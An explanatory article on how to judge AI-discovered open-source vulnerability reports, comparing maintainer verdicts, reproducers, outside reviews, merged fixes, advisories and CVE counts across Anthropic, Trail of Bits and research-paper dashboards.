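# Maintainer confirmation and accepted fixes as the test of AI-found vulnerabilities

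## Why maintainers are asked to judge AI vulnerability reports

Open-source software has source code that anyone may read, copy and change. Each project has maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes to the code and decide how to handle reports of security flaws. Many of them do this in their spare time. These reports used to come from users, security researchers and automated testing tools. In 2025 and 2026 they began to arrive in bulk from AI systems, which can read a codebase, identify suspected flaws and write them up. People who evaluate these AI systems want to know how many of the reports are right, and they often ask the maintainers.

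By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had counted 37,966 candidate flaws found by its Claude models and had sent 5,087 findings to the maintainers of 680 projects. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" but rated Anthropic's as equal to human work and sometimes better, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Still, contributors to a guide from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports open-source infrastructure projects, warn that people with no expertise can now produce convincing reports that are wrong, so someone has to separate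 these from the valid ones. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026) estimates that this takes one to eight hours per report, which would be about 5,000 to 41,000 hours for Anthropic's 5,087 findings.

### Bugs, vulnerabilities and threat models

A bug is a defect that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. CNCF's *Handling Vulnerability Reports* (2026) defines a vulnerability as a flaw that an attacker can exploit to compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Many vulnerabilities start as bugs, but attackers cannot exploit most bugs.

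The same defect can be a vulnerability on one installation and not on another. A hypothetical file server crashes at startup if any line in its settings file is longer than 4,096 characters, because the text overruns the memory set aside for it. This is a real defect, and anyone can see it happen. But on an ordinary installation only the administrator can edit the settings file, and the administrator can already switch the server off, so the crash doesn't let anyone do something they couldn't do before. If a hosting company lets each of its customers write part of the file, the same crash is a vulnerability, because one customer can take the server down for all the others.

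The two cases differ in their assumption about who may write the settings file. A project's threat model consists of such assumptions about which attackers and uses the project defends against and which it does not. If the file server's maintainers state that they trust whoever writes the settings, the crash is an ordinary bug, and the hosting company has used the program in a way they never promised to protect. CNCF's contributors give a similar example from practice: if a program already needs root access (full control of the machine) to run, using it to take privileged actions is not a vulnerability. They advise projects to write down their threat model and list the kinds of bug that people often report but that do not count as vulnerabilities. If a project has written nothing down, only its maintainers know the assumptions, so neither an AI system nor its operator can check a finding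 against them before reporting it.

### What happens to a report

If an AI system finds the long-line crash, its operator decides whether to report it and what to send. Most well-run projects take reports privately, either at an address listed in a file called SECURITY.md or through a form on GitHub, the code-hosting site, because an attacker who reads about a flaw early can use it before a fix exists. The *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects*, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), recommends that the project acknowledge the report within a day or two. This acknowledgement confirms only that the report arrived, since nobody has assessed it yet.

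Maintainers triage the report, which is its first real assessment. In a small project all of them may take part, while the OpenSSF guide suggests a team of three to seven for a larger one. They need to know which steps produced the behaviour and which versions are involved, and they may question the finder. Under the guide, they can conclude that the software is working as intended, or that the report is a feature request, describes a bug, or describes a vulnerability. The security process continues only if they conclude that it describes a vulnerability. Otherwise they close the security report, and the finder may refile it as an ordinary issue.

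The project and the finder of a vulnerability try to agree on an embargo, a period in which both keep the flaw private. The finder has more bargaining power because it can publish when its deadline runs out. Anthropic's default deadline has been 90 days. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

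During the embargo, the maintainers write and test a fix in private. The finder may have suggested a fix, but CNCF's contributors warn finders that the final change may not resemble theirs. The maintainers then merge the fix into the project's main source and build a release for users to install. They set the disclosure date and publish an advisory that lists the affected versions and the fixed one.

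The flaw may receive one or both of two identifiers. A CVE record is a public entry with a unique number for one vulnerability. CVE-2026-4747, for example, is a flaw that Claude found in the FreeBSD operating system. Only a CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, may assign the number. Software companies, open-source projects, research groups and bug-bounty firms can be CNAs. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the CNA whose scope fits best, often the software's supplier, gets the first chance to assign the number. If the supplier determines that a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree.

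The other identifier belongs to a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA), a notice that maintainers can draft privately on GitHub and publish once a fix is out. According to GitHub's *Repository security advisories*, GitHub is a CNA and can add a CVE number on request, unless another CNA covers the project. An advisory can be in triage, draft, published or closed, so a GHSA identifier does not prove that the project has published anything.

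Maintainers decide whether a reported vulnerability is real and how to fix it, and they usually control the advisory. The finder sets the disclosure deadline, and an outside body may assign the CVE number.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can also test an AI system on software whose flaws they already know. They use old versions with recorded vulnerabilities, or plant flaws themselves, then compare the system's reports with the list of known flaws to count hits, false alarms and misses. They could use OWASP WebGoat, a deliberately insecure training program, for such a test. The CVE Program forbids assigning CVE numbers to flaws planted for teaching or research.

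Real software in daily use comes with no list of its flaws. An evaluator can look up a reported flaw only if someone has already recorded it, in which case the AI system's report is a duplicate. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in the code, so the evaluator cannot count the ones the system missed. The evaluator can still check whether the claim in each report is true. That requires someone to supply a ground truth, meaning a verdict that the scorer treats as correct.

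### Four ways to check a finding

Evaluators can choose from four checks. All four can give consistent results for the file server and still mislead an unwary reader about what the AI system found.

| Check | Question | Result for the file server |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducer | Does this input make the program misbehave? | Yes, every time |
| Review by an outside security firm | Do independent specialists think the defect is real, and how serious do they think it is? | A real memory error, perhaps of medium severity |
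| Working exploit | Can someone turn the defect into an attack? | Yes, for anyone who can write the settings file |
| Maintainer's verdict | Does the project regard this as a vulnerability under its own policy? | No, an ordinary bug |

A reproducer is an input or program that triggers the flaw on demand. A working reproducer is strong evidence that the software misbehaves, provided the test runs the software itself. When Claude found its first Firefox bug for Anthropic, one researcher confirmed it on a separate virtual machine with the latest release, and two colleagues repeated the check. The team then reported the bug to Mozilla, the browser's developer, with a proposed patch. CNCF's contributors have received demonstrations that didn't run the application itself. Some were only unit tests, which call one piece of code in isolation. In others, the model had written code resembling the application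 and attacked that, which the contributors take as a hint that the real application may not be vulnerable.

Anthropic has engaged six outside firms to reproduce findings, decide whether each is a real bug and rate its severity. By 2 November they had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2 per cent. Anthropic has to include duplicates of known issues and "won't fix" bugs in that rate, including bugs outside the project's threat model, because the firms reach their verdict before the maintainers have seen the report. It also concedes that a firm can err in either direction. The rate is decent evidence that the defects exist, but much weaker evidence that the projects would call them vulnerabilities. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the maintainer of the file-transfer tool curl found that 19 of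 the first 34 Anthropic reports he assessed were not vulnerabilities. His count cannot refute the firms' rate, because it is unfinished, covers only one project and measures something different.

A working exploit is stronger evidence than a crash because it shows what an attacker would gain. Arapov said that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", since the engineer can verify it at once. But the exploit's writer chooses the conditions under which it runs. Aniszczyk and colleagues complain of impressive findings that require root access, or a configuration that the project tells users never to adopt. An exploit that relies on the file server's settings file could run any command on the machine, and the maintainers could still reasonably dismiss it, because the administrator who wrote the file could have run that command anyway.

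A vulnerability report raises two questions. The first is whether the defect is real, which a competent outsider can often settle by examining the code. The second is whether the project regards the defect as a vulnerability, which depends on its threat model. Anthropic's trial of its OSS Scanner, a service that sends AI findings to maintainers without human review, shows how easily a reader can confuse the two. Penetration testers assessed 97 findings rated high or critical in 48 projects. They found one invalid and 96 genuine, of which 85 were fit for disclosure and 11 were duplicates. Anthropic still warns that the scanner's reports may overstate severity or misread a project's security assumptions. The count offers limited reassurance about those errors because the testers did not set the projects' assumptions.

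### The case for the maintainer, and where it weakens

Maintainers know which parts of the code an outsider can reach, how people normally deploy the program and which inputs it treats as trusted. CNCF's contributors call them "better placed" to weed out false positives and flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Under the CVE Program's rules, CNAs should also accept a supplier's confirmation that a flaw is a vulnerability. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when the two disagree on severity, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*.

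Aniszczyk and colleagues go further, arguing that no third party, human or machine, can rate someone else's risk, because it cannot see how that person has set up the software or what other defences are in place. Taken strictly, this argument applies to maintainers too, since the risk falls on whoever runs the program and a maintainer does not see every installation. For example, the hosting company knows how it has set up and protected the file server, but the server's maintainers do not.

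Maintainers also have no stake in the AI system's score, whereas an AI developer gains from a high count and a firm it hires has an incentive to please it. Anthropic does offer eligible maintainers six months of a paid Claude plan for free, but this tie is a weak reason to distrust their verdicts. However, confirming a vulnerability commits maintainers to a private patch, a prompt release and the paperwork for an advisory, so a tired volunteer may prefer to call it an ordinary bug.

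Even when maintainers are knowledgeable and fair, evaluators face three difficulties: silence, defensive fixes and disputed rejections. Silence is the most common in Anthropic's figures, and an unanswered report may be wrong, or it may be correct and still waiting for review. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the 5,087 reported findings by 2 November, leaving more than a quarter unanswered. Anthropic counts any response as an acknowledgement, whether or not the maintainer agreed. Some of the projects that hadn't responded had probably had only days to do so, since the public ledger already marked findings dated 31 October as disclosed.

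A defensive fix is a change that maintainers make to stop the reports, publicity or automated scanner alerts about a flaw they don't think endangers anyone. For example, a file server's maintainers might add a length check in ten minutes because that is quicker than arguing. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* counts a finding as patched once a patch has landed after the report went out, whatever the maintainers' reasons. This fix would therefore count the same as an emergency fix for a flaw that attackers could use.

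People also contest some rejections, since a maintainer may misread a report or defend a threat model that no longer fits how people use the software. The CVE Program lets any party dispute a determination. The hosting company could fairly object that its customers can crash the file server, whatever the server's authors intended. An evaluator who treats the authors' judgment as ground truth would still score the AI system's report as a false alarm.

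## Choosing which response counts as confirmation

Maintainers don't always say explicitly that a finding is a vulnerability under their policy. They may answer an email, label an issue, merge a change or publish an advisory, so an evaluator has to decide which of these to count as confirmation. This choice can change the confirmation rate severalfold. By 2 November 2026, maintainers had responded to 71.5 per cent of the findings Anthropic had sent them and had patched 12.4 per cent.

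### The responses in order

A project can respond to a report in six ways, usually in this order: it acknowledges the report, accepts it as a bug, confirms it as a vulnerability, merges a fix, releases the fix, and publishes an advisory or obtains a CVE number. Projects often skip a step or take it privately, so an evaluator can't infer from a later response that the earlier ones happened.

Suppose the operator of an AI system reports the file server's long-line crash, and a maintainer answers, "Thanks, I'll look at this next week." This acknowledgement shows only that the report arrived, since the maintainer may not have read past the title. Rejections also count as acknowledgements, so the number of acknowledgements could be just as high if every report were wrong.

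A maintainer who accepts a report as a bug has looked at it and agrees that the software misbehaves. The maintainer may show this by labelling the issue, without writing to the finder. *Compatibility at a Cost* (2026) examines software kits for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to outside tools. It counts 15 of 20 reports on the Python kit as "acknowledged" because the maintainers tagged them "ready for work". That tag is better evidence than a reply, since it means the maintainers think there is work to do. The study presents the flaws as vulnerabilities, but maintainers could put the same tag on an ordinary bug, such as a misspelt error message.

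A project confirms a flaw as a vulnerability when it states that the flaw is one under its own policy. This establishes that the flaw falls inside the project's threat model, but not how serious it is or when it will be fixed. A security team may confirm a vulnerability without first accepting the report as an ordinary bug, and outsiders can't see the confirmation during an embargo. Patch the Planet is a programme in which engineers from the security company Trail of Bits use OpenAI's models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. In its first week, several projects took reports through private channels, so the public tally undercounts the work, according to Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026).

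A merged fix shows that the maintainers accepted a change to the code, but they may have accepted it for reasons other than security. In that first week the engineers opened 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), and the projects merged 37. The merged changes included new tests, automated security scanning and features that maintainers had been meaning to add, so 37 is not a count of repaired flaws, let alone of vulnerabilities. A fix may also be incomplete. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of what AI systems can do in vulnerability research, cites a study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

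Maintainers can merge a fix without replying to the report. The evaluator then has to check that the change touches the reported code and came after the report. Even then, the report may not have prompted the change, because somebody else may have reported the same flaw or the maintainers may have rewritten the code for another reason. Who wrote the change doesn't show whether the report prompted it either. The maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web clients and servers, wrote and merged all eight fixes for a group of flaws that Trail of Bits had reported privately. Trail of Bits (2026) lists these fixes under the maintainers' names in its record of the week's public changes, so a count of only the changes written by the reporting engineers would miss all eight.

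A released fix is one that users can install. It is no stronger evidence than a merged fix that the maintainers considered the bug a vulnerability, because an ordinary release includes whatever they have merged since the last one. Maintainers can also release a fix without merging it into the main source, for instance when only an older supported version still contains the faulty code. Users may remain vulnerable after a release. Lbath and colleagues cite evidence that a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of an enterprise's machines.

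An advisory that the project itself publishes is usually the best public evidence of confirmation, since the project is telling its users that they have a security problem. A CVE record is weaker evidence if an outside CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigned the number, and a GitHub Security Advisory (GHSA) identifier may belong to an unpublished draft. Neither identifier settles severity. For example, OpenSSL rated CVE-2025-15467 high, while the US standards agency NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10, which is critical.

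A project may issue an identifier before it has a fix, or ship a fix and never publish an advisory. Some projects assign no CVE numbers at all. In *What AI Security Research Looks Like When It Works*, Fort (2026) treats a CVE from a well-secured project as the test of the system built by his company, AISLE, because maintainers such as OpenSSL's have strong reasons to reject a finding that isn't clear-cut. AISLE had more than 100 CVEs by early 2026. Fort also claims that projects that don't assign CVEs accepted several hundred similar findings, without rejecting any. He is selling the system, and readers can't look up those findings in the CVE list. But if he is right, an evaluator who counted only CVE records would miss most of the findings that maintainers accepted.

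### A dashboard with no row for confirmation

Anthropic's dashboard comes with a glossary that explains what each number means. These are the counts for 2 November 2026, with shares of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers.

| Label | Count | What puts a finding in the count | Share of reported findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | Claude produced a distinct crash or suspected flaw | Not applicable |
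| Reviewed by external security firms | 6,376 | An outside firm examined it | Not applicable |
| Confirmed valid | 6,009 | An outside firm judged it real | Not applicable |
| Total reported to maintainers | 5,087 | A report went to the maintainers | 100% |
| Acknowledged by maintainer | 3,635 | The maintainers responded | 71.5% |
| Patched upstream | 629 | The maintainers fixed it after the report | 12.4% |
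| CVEs and GHSAs assigned | 733 identifiers | A project or CNA issued an identifier | Cannot be calculated from the totals |

The dashboard has no count of findings that maintainers confirmed as vulnerabilities. Its "acknowledged" stage covers any response, and the next stage is "patched". Confirmations could exceed the 3,635 acknowledgements, because Anthropic counts patches whether or not the maintainers replied, and a maintainer who fixes a flaw without replying may well regard it as a vulnerability. Some of the 629 patched findings may never have had an answer, so dividing 629 by 3,635 doesn't give the share of answered reports that led to a patch.

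A reader can get somewhat closer by filtering the dashboard by maintainer-assigned severity. The filtered view shows how many findings have no rating. Maintainers typically publish a rating in an advisory, so a finding with one has probably passed the project's own assessment. The filter would still leave out any vulnerability that a project fixed without rating it.

The label "Confirmed valid" is the most likely to mislead. It records the outside firms' verdict, not the maintainers', and includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings. Anthropic uses "confirmed" similarly in its disclosure policy, where it writes that a human researcher has generally "reviewed and confirmed" a finding before the report goes out.

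The firms' confirmation rate of 94.2 per cent applies only to the findings they reviewed. Of the 5,087 findings reported to maintainers, 1,862 came through the outside firms. Anthropic sent the other 3,225, or 63.4 per cent, directly to maintainers without the same independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. It warns that this group may contain false positives. Multiplying 5,087 by 94.2 per cent to estimate the number of real flaws would apply the rate mostly to reports that no firm had reviewed.

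Anthropic defines "patched" in two slightly different ways. On the main page, it counts flaws for which maintainers have "created and released fixes". Its glossary requires only that a patch "has landed" after the report, which developers normally say of a change they have merged. If the file server's maintainers had merged a length check but not yet built a release, the crash would count as patched only under the glossary's definition. The difference may be small in practice, but readers would have to check the projects' releases to learn how many fixes users can install.

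Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the firms' verdicts, though a lagging one. This is reasonable, because maintainers usually have to do some work to patch a bug, whereas a firm can give its verdict without them. But 12.4 per cent isn't a measure of accuracy, because the other 87.6 per cent includes reports that maintainers have rejected, accepted but not yet fixed, or not answered.

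Identifiers are even harder to convert into findings. The 733 identifiers, 230 CVE records and 503 GHSAs, outnumber the patched findings. One finding may have both kinds, or even two CVE records. For example, a single flaw in FreeBSD's terminal code appears as CVE-2026-5398 and CVE-2026-6386. One advisory can also cover several findings. FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, has three advisories that each cover the same three findings. Anthropic also counts identifiers whether or not a patch has shipped. Fewer than half of the 230 CVE records appear on the public list, because the rest await disclosure or publication.

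In May the dashboard used a different definition. As quoted on a security mailing list, Anthropic then reported 97 patched findings, 88 of which had a CVE or GHSA. The November figure of 733 counts identifiers across all findings, including unpatched ones, so it can't be compared with the 88 to measure growth.

Even totals with a fixed definition need a date. Three of Anthropic's totals, including the numbers of reports and acknowledgements, were lower in November than in October because it had stopped counting many reported findings that duplicated others of its own, and some that it had withdrawn. In May, the share acknowledged was 90.9 per cent by Anthropic's counts at the time. Garrity (2026), who checked the public ledger behind the dashboard for the security company VulnCheck, noted in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that it went without an update from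 22 May until late summer.

### The Patch the Planet figures

The word "confirmed" causes a different problem on Trail of Bits' Patch the Planet dashboard, which lists 2,036 "potential bugs reported" across 70 codebases. Of these, 1,357 are "reported + confirmed", 213 have a fix proposed upstream but not yet merged, and 466 have a fix merged upstream. A reader skimming the dashboard might think that maintainers had confirmed 1,357 reports and were preparing to fix them.

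This can't be right, because the three groups add up to 2,036, and Trail of Bits notes that that total includes reports closed during triage. Every closed report must therefore be in one of the groups. Those closed without a proposed fix can't be among the open or merged fixes, so they must be among the 1,357. That group appears to contain every report that has no fix yet, including some that projects may have turned down.

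The dashboard doesn't define "confirmed". The closest thing to a definition is on the programme's home page, Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, where the "reported + confirmed" group has the caption "Awaiting patch". That group contains 1,376 of the page's 2,055 reports. The other 679 have written fixes, of which 207 are open and 472 are merged. The dashboard also has 679 written fixes but 19 fewer reports in total, so the whole difference is in "reported + confirmed", as we would expect if new reports joined that group as soon as somebody filed them.

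"Confirmed" may mean only that the engineers checked the findings themselves, since they triage the AI system's findings before reporting them. Their check could be good. One maintainer quoted on the home page calls the findings "all correct" and realistic about the threat, and another reports nine new vulnerabilities in four days. But Trail of Bits chose which comments to display, and comments from a few satisfied maintainers don't show what share of the findings was confirmed across some 70 codebases.

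The 466 merged fixes, 22.9 per cent of the reports, are more useful because maintainers had to accept each one. Still, they are fixes for "potential bugs", and many issues in the list that Trail of Bits publishes have the severity "info" or "undetermined". One concerns documentation that wrongly describes some private data as encrypted. It is accurate to say that maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of the 2,036 reported potential bugs, but not that they had confirmed 466 vulnerabilities.

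### What research papers call confirmed

Researchers use "confirmation" for anything from an AI model's opinion to a developer's fix. In *PROBE* (2026), which compares the bugs that coding agents find with those that maintainers fix, an AI verifier confirms or rejects each suspected bug. To confirm a bug with high confidence, the verifier must be certain that a maintainer "would actually consider this a bug". The instructions sensibly cap its confidence at low if its demonstration had to replace parts of the program with stand-ins, or if it relied on reasoning because a demonstration wasn't feasible. The result is still a prediction of the maintainers' response, and a verifier that misunderstands the project's threat model could be highly confident in a wrong prediction.

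Lbath and colleagues require someone other than the AI system to judge the result. They count a discovery as correct if the maintainer, the vendor or an independent check confirms that it is a real vulnerability. This broad definition lets them compare evidence from many kinds of source, but two systems with the same share of correct findings may have had those findings judged by very different parties. For example, the file server crash could count as correct if an outside firm confirmed that it was a vulnerability, even if the maintainers had rejected the report.

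*FuzzAgent* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the researchers' judgment with the maintainers'. The paper's system automates fuzzing, which runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to provoke crashes. It recorded 1,098 crash reports in 20 software libraries and reduced them to 128 candidate bugs. The researchers tried to reproduce these and eliminated 20, then dropped six more after hearing from maintainers. They describe the remaining 102 as confirmed bugs.

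The paper's full list marks only 90 of the 102 bugs as confirmed or fixed by the project. The other 12 are marked "reported", so for now the main evidence for them is the researchers' own review. The paper is also inconsistent about the 90, which are "acknowledged or fixed" in the abstract but "acknowledged and fixed" in a later passage. Most of the bugs are memory or arithmetic errors that could matter for security, but the paper mentions only four CVE numbers, all for flaws in the video library libaom. The same experiment therefore produced 102, 90 or four confirmed bugs, depending on whether the test is the researchers' own review, some form of acceptance by maintainers, or a CVE.

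Lyu and colleagues were strict about which reports they counted. Of those they dropped, maintainers regarded three as expected behaviour under unwritten rules and deferred two as outside the scope of the current release. Only one was a mistake in the test program. The software did fail on the input in the two deferred cases, and a researcher who wanted a higher count could have kept them as real bugs. Leaving them out keeps the 102 closer to what maintainers would accept, even though 12 still lacked a verdict.

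*TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system that passes code through a series of AI models found 203 "confirmed zero-day vulnerabilities" in open-source software, meaning flaws that the developers did not previously know about. "Confirmed" here means that the development teams confirmed and fixed the flaws, which is a demanding standard. Of the 203, 118 also have published CVE records. For the other 85, the article doesn't explain whether the teams called the flaws vulnerabilities or simply fixed them. It also doesn't give the number of reports sent, so the 203 could be nearly all of them or a small fraction.

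Two studies of AI-assisted fuzzing are clearer because they make narrower claims. *FunFuzz* (2026) tests compilers, which turn source code into something a machine can run. It labels a bug "Confirmed" only if an upstream developer has acknowledged it as a real defect on the project's official tracker, and it labels duplicates and pending reports separately. It reports 39 confirmed bugs in the GCC compiler and 41 in Clang. *Once4All* (2025) tests solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. It lists 45 bugs reported, 43 confirmed by developers and 40 fixed, so readers can compare the confirmations with the total number of reports. Both studies count ordinary bugs, so their figures would not support a claim about vulnerabilities.

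### Matching the response to the claim

To choose which response counts as confirmation, an evaluator can write out the full claim and ask how likely the maintainers would be to give each response if the claim were false. Maintainers who thought the file server crash was harmless might well answer the email, and might even add a length check just to close the report. They would be unlikely to publish an advisory telling every user to upgrade. The reply is therefore almost no evidence that they consider the crash a vulnerability, the length check is weak evidence, and the advisory is good evidence.

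| Claim | Response to count | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The reports are reaching maintainers | A reply from a person | An automatic receipt |
| The AI system finds real defects | The maintainers' agreement that the software misbehaves, or a merged fix for the reported defect | Any reply |
| The AI system finds vulnerabilities | The project's statement that the flaw is a vulnerability under its policy, or an advisory that the project published | A merged fix, a work label, or a CVE record that the project didn't agree to |
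| The AI system writes acceptable patches | A merge of the system's own patch, with any edits noted | A fix that the maintainers wrote themselves |
| Users can protect themselves | A release that contains the fix | A fix merged but not released |

One set of reports can support several of these claims with different numbers. OpenSSL's security release of 27 January 2026 fixed 12 flaws that AISLE's system had found, and the project's chief technology officer publicly credited the company with reporting all 12. Fort says the accepted patch came from the AI system in five cases. So the count is 12 for finding vulnerabilities and five for writing patches that OpenSSL accepted. Fort doesn't say how many findings AISLE sent to OpenSSL in total, so neither number is a success rate.

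If a project doesn't issue advisories or CVE numbers, the evaluator can accept a plain statement from a maintainer in an email or on the issue tracker, and should keep the wording so others can check it. Without such a statement, the evaluator has to make a smaller claim. For example, the November dashboard supports the claim that maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 reported findings, but not that they had confirmed 3,635 vulnerabilities.

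It also helps to record each response separately, with its date, author and a link, instead of using a single "confirmed" column. The entry for the file server crash might then show a reply on 3 March, a bug label on 10 March, a merged length check on 12 March and nothing under "vulnerability". Readers could include the crash in a count of defects and leave it out of a count of vulnerabilities.

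## Preparing reports so that the answer is informative

Whether maintainers confirm a flaw can depend on how it is reported. An operator could tell a file server's maintainers that long lines in a settings file "may corrupt memory", or send them a settings file that crashes the current release, along with a tested patch. The maintainers are more likely to confirm the second report, although both describe the same flaw. Some choices made before sending a report raise the confirmation rate by improving the findings, while others reduce the work needed to confirm them. An evaluator who can't tell which happened may credit the AI system with work that someone else did.

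### Review before sending

If people discard an AI system's wrong findings before reporting the rest, maintainers will confirm a larger share of the reports, but that share measures the system and its reviewers together. Suppose a system produces 100 findings, 30 of them real, and a perfect reviewer discards the other 70. Maintainers could then confirm all 30 reports, and a reader who saw only that result wouldn't learn that 70 per cent of the system's findings were wrong. To judge the system itself, an evaluator also needs the number of findings before review.

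Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), the company validates each finding for security impact, and a security engineer reviews every report from an automated system before it is sent. Anthropic commits to such a review only "generally". OpenAI's written commitment is firmer, but the company reserves the right to deviate from it and uses its own staff as reviewers. Anthropic has outside firms review some of its reports and publishes how many findings they rejected.

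Review is also slow. While Anthropic's researchers were checking and reporting Claude's first Firefox bug, Claude found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk, without checking each crash or being sure it mattered for security. Anthropic submitted 112 reports, and the work uncovered 22 vulnerabilities (Anthropic, 2026). Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs in all, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). If each vulnerability came from one report, about a fifth of the reports described vulnerabilities. This fraction doesn't measure the accuracy of Claude's vulnerability claims, because Mozilla had asked for crashes whether or not they were security flaws. Mozilla also helped Anthropic learn which test cases it cared about, so the later reports had an advantage over the first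 ones.

### Why pooling two routes blurs the rate

Anthropic publishes a single count of patched findings that combines firm-reviewed reports with direct ones, which skip that review and "may contain false positives". In November the count equalled 12.4 per cent of all reports. Depending on how those patches were split between the two routes, the patch rate could be anywhere from zero to 33.8 per cent for firm-reviewed reports and from zero to 19.5 per cent for direct ones.

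A pooled confirmation rate can also change when nothing has improved. In May, 70.7 per cent of the reports were direct, by the counts in Anthropic's dashboard at the time, and by November the share was 63.4 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that maintainers always confirm 60 per cent of firm-reviewed reports and 20 per cent of direct ones. The pooled rate would still have risen from 31.7 to 34.6 per cent, because direct reports made up a smaller share of the total.

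Separate rates for reviewed and direct reports would help, but the gap between them wouldn't measure the effect of review alone. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity flaws for the reviewed reports, so the two groups probably contain different kinds of finding. The direct group is also mixed. In May Anthropic said it sent direct reports at the maintainers' request, but it now lists such requests as only one of its reasons. Maintainers who asked for unchecked findings have agreed to sort through mistakes and are probably more likely to answer than those who didn't ask. A fairer test would take findings from one pool, randomly assign them to be reviewed or sent directly, and use only projects that had agreed to take both kinds of report.

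### Reproducers and patches

A reproducer improves the findings and makes them easier for maintainers to confirm. Mozilla initially had language models look for flaws by reading the code, but false positives made this impractical at scale. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes a later system in which the model writes and runs a test case, so it can discard suspected flaws that it can't reproduce. A reproducer also saves maintainers work. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Do excellent vulnerability reports* that maintainers need one to understand the problem and test the fix, and have to write it themselves if the reporter doesn't supply it.

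Some organisations no longer accept reports without a working proof of concept. GitHub requires one for reports about its own products, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, and Anthropic requires one from people who report flaws to it.

Even when a reproducer works, the project must still decide whether the bug counts as a vulnerability under its policy. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that in November Anthropic's OSS Scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities with reproducers, and curl confirmed five. The report should also list anything the reproducer changed or assumed. When Mozilla's system looks for ways out of the sandbox, the restricted process that displays web pages, the model is allowed to alter Firefox's source code, but only code that runs inside that process. This is a fair test because Mozilla's sandbox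 reports assume that an attacker has already taken over the process. If the model altered code outside the sandbox, it could remove the defence it was supposed to defeat.

Requiring a reproducer can exclude real flaws, since some are hard to demonstrate automatically. One Firefox bug that Mozilla published would let a compromised web-page process send an image for a more privileged process to decode. An attacker could use this only with a second flaw, in the image decoder. Finding the first bug required reasoning about which inputs the privileged process should trust, which Mozilla calls difficult to automate. An evaluator who discards every finding without a reproducer should claim to have measured only the reproducible ones.

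A patch attached to a report mainly makes it easier for maintainers to agree. Stenberg values even a patch that gets 80 per cent of the way to a fix, and the Firefox team told Anthropic that candidate patches were one of three things that helped it trust the reports. A patch that stops the reproducer from triggering the bug and passes the project's tests is also some evidence that the diagnosis is right. But a proposed fix can be badly wrong. One of the 45 curl findings had the correct behaviour backwards, and its recommended change would have introduced the vulnerability that the finding warned about.

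Including a patch with a report probably raises the number of merged fixes more than the number of confirmed vulnerabilities, since a ready-made change is quick to merge. An evaluator who counts merges should therefore group reports with patches separately from those without.

### Saying that AI was used

Labelling a report as AI-generated can change how carefully people read it. Anthropic labels its reports clearly, and Stenberg writes that it rarely matters to a security team how the reporter found a problem. But according to Adventures in Nodeland's *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), a triager for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser, gives much more attention to a report after realising that a human is behind it. Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) claims on the oss-security mailing list that many projects now discard AI-generated submissions and no longer tell reporters that a finding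 was invalid, but he gives no figures for how often this happens.

The AI label could therefore lower the confirmation rate even if the findings are no worse. Leaving it off would be dishonest and might not help, since the Node.js triager says almost all incoming reports are AI-written anyway. It is better to keep the label and name a person who understands the flaw and will answer questions. Naming someone makes it easier for maintainers to agree with the report, and may improve it if that person corrects mistakes.

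Maintainers may also use AI to judge the reports. The same triager reviews them with an AI agent, sometimes Claude, and challenges its conclusions until the agent either produces a long rebuttal of the report or, more rarely, shows that the vulnerability is real. The human still decides. But an evaluator testing Claude could receive a verdict that Claude helped the maintainer reach, and the report and the verdict might reflect the same blind spot, so it is worth asking the project how it assessed the report.

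### Sending many reports at once

Sending more reports leaves maintainers less time for each. curl had enrolled in the scanner, and all 45 findings arrived in one automated email, along with 23 ordinary bugs. Stenberg filed the 45 as separate issues over several days to reduce the impact on his team, which reached a first verdict on every one. Anthropic's policy is to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project large volumes of reports. Even so, some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down because they need more time to design patches, according to a passage quoted by longform.social.

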